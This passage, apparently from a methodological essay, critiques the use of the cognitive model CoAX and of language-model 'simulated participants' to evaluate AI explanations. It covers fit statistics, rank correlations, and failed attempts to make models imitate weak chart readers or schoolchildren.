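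Because the settings came from the same people's answers, the correlation shows that CoAX can reproduce these groups' averages, but not that it would predict the answers of new people.

Its fit to individual answers was much looser. On average (a geometric mean), CoAX gave the participant's actual answer a probability of about 73% with attributions, 68% with importance and 63% without explanations. Guessing would give 50%. These figures beat the three machine-learning alternatives in the study, but CoAX also has more settings to adjust. A common measure that penalises extra settings is

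BIC = 2 × n × L + k × ln(n),

where n is the number of answers, k is the number of fitted settings and L is the average of −ln(the probability given to the actual answer). Lower is better. With attributions, a small neural network scored 21.3 and CoAX 25.7, although the paper marks CoAX as the best fit. The published figures match this formula with n = 18. By the same formula, a model that always gives 50% and has no settings would score 25.0, which is slightly better than CoAX's average with or without explanations. The group averages are therefore better evidence for CoAX than its predictions of individual answers.

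CoAX also can't represent poor graph reading. It receives the contributions as numbers, so a simulated participant never misreads a bar. Bin Rawshan and colleagues leave adding perception to future work and say that shape plots would require further changes. They recommend CoAX for generating hypotheses, and say that firm conclusions still require real participants. One of its hypotheses is that people predict the model's output better with attributions as the number of features increases to nine. This may be wrong for people who lose track of nine bars, and the participants whose data informed CoAX's settings never saw more than five.

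### Language models as participants

A language model can answer questions about almost any explanation, including a plot shown as an image. *Evaluating Explanations Through LLMs* (Bombassei De Bona, Dominici and colleagues, 2024) gave seven models the tasks from a user study of counterfactual and causal explanations. It distinguished reaching the same conclusions as people, such as which explanation is more helpful, from giving the same ratings. The models reproduced most of the study's conclusions. *ConSim* (2025) used language models to test concept-based explanations on a much larger scale, but presented this as a way to decide which human studies are worth running.

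Kenny, Amoukou and Bewley (2026), in *Beyond Proxy Metrics*, tested 14 models on adaptations of five user studies. In four of them, they checked whether the models' average results ranked the explanations in the same order as people's did. In the fifth, they checked whether the models, like people, were less willing to follow advice that required larger changes. The average rank correlation was 0.65, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no relation.

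Like a student sample, a language model can rank explanations correctly even if its scores are wrong, provided the errors are similar for each explanation. In one of the original studies, people got 63.6% of answers right after learning from counterfactuals and 61.4% after causal explanations. If a model scores 30 points too high with counterfactuals and 33 points too high with causal explanations, the order reverses. Rankings are therefore least reliable when scores are close, which is when researchers most need help.

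Three of the five studies compared only three conditions. A random order of three conditions has a correlation of at least 0.5 with the correct order half the time, so a positive result for one model is weak evidence. The agreement of most of the 14 models with people is stronger evidence, although models trained on similar data may make similar mistakes. The comparison also favours explanations that need little graph reading, because Kenny and colleagues gave the models feature attributions as numbers in text.

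Running a model more times makes its ranking more stable but not necessarily more accurate. With 100 runs, the models reproduced an average of 93.4% of the pairwise orders they gave with the full data. This figure measures the models' agreement with their own results. Kenny and colleagues also point out that repeated answers from one model don't show that it has reproduced the differences between people.

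### Simulating weak graph readers

Panda (2026), in *LLM-Based Visualization Evaluation*, tried to create these differences directly by instructing Claude 4.6 Sonnet to answer the VLAT, the 53-question chart-reading test, as someone with low, medium or high visualization literacy. The low-literacy description included rarely seeing charts and sometimes confusing axis labels with values. This description was meant to represent roughly the bottom 16% of people, who get at most about half of the questions right.

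| Assigned literacy | Correct, with images | Correct, with text descriptions |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 75% | 98% |
| Medium | 73% | 97% |
| High | 75% | 97% |
| None assigned | 69% | 97% |

People averaged about 65%. The "low" reader did as well as the "high" one and better than the average person. The gaps between the "low" and "high" readers on individual questions were unrelated to how well those questions separate strong human readers from weak ones (correlations of −0.08 with images and −0.15 with text). Panda tested only one model, with ten answers per question, so other models or instructions might do better. But a researcher who used these simulated readers to look for an effect of graph literacy would have wrongly concluded that it makes no difference.

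Researchers who simulate schoolchildren have the same problem. In *"Act Like a 5th Grader" is Not Enough* (2026), models that played Norwegian fifth-graders got nearly perfect scores on a reading test, while real pupils averaged 68.7%. Random guessing averaged 37.8%, but it matched the spread of the pupils' scores better than the models did. *Towards Valid Student Simulation with Large Language Models* (2026) attributes such failures to a "competence paradox", in which a capable model can't "unknow" what a novice has yet to learn. *Too Smart for Its Own Good?* (2026) calls it "competence leakage" when a simulated learner expresses knowledge it is not supposed to have.

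Language models can still help before a study begins. *UnexpectedParrots* (2026) uses simulated participants to check whether groups might interpret a question differently, so that researchers can fix the wording before people see it. A researcher with twenty versions of a shape plot could also use a language model to choose a few for testing on people. But if the model discards a version that only weak readers would have preferred, the later study can't reveal the mistake.

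Neither CoAX nor a language model can show how well an untested group understands an explanation. Researchers could add a strategy to CoAX in which people mistake a curve's slope for its height, and calculate how this would affect their answers. They would still need to test people to find out how many make the mistake. A language model may have learned from text that some people struggle with charts, but researchers would have to collect those people's answers to know whether the model's answers match.

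In the earlier example of a quiz that removed every weak reader, the plot's advantage among the public could lie anywhere in a range of 110 points. Simulating a thousand weak readers would not narrow that range, but testing fifty real ones, divided between the plot and the text, would narrow it to about 15 points.
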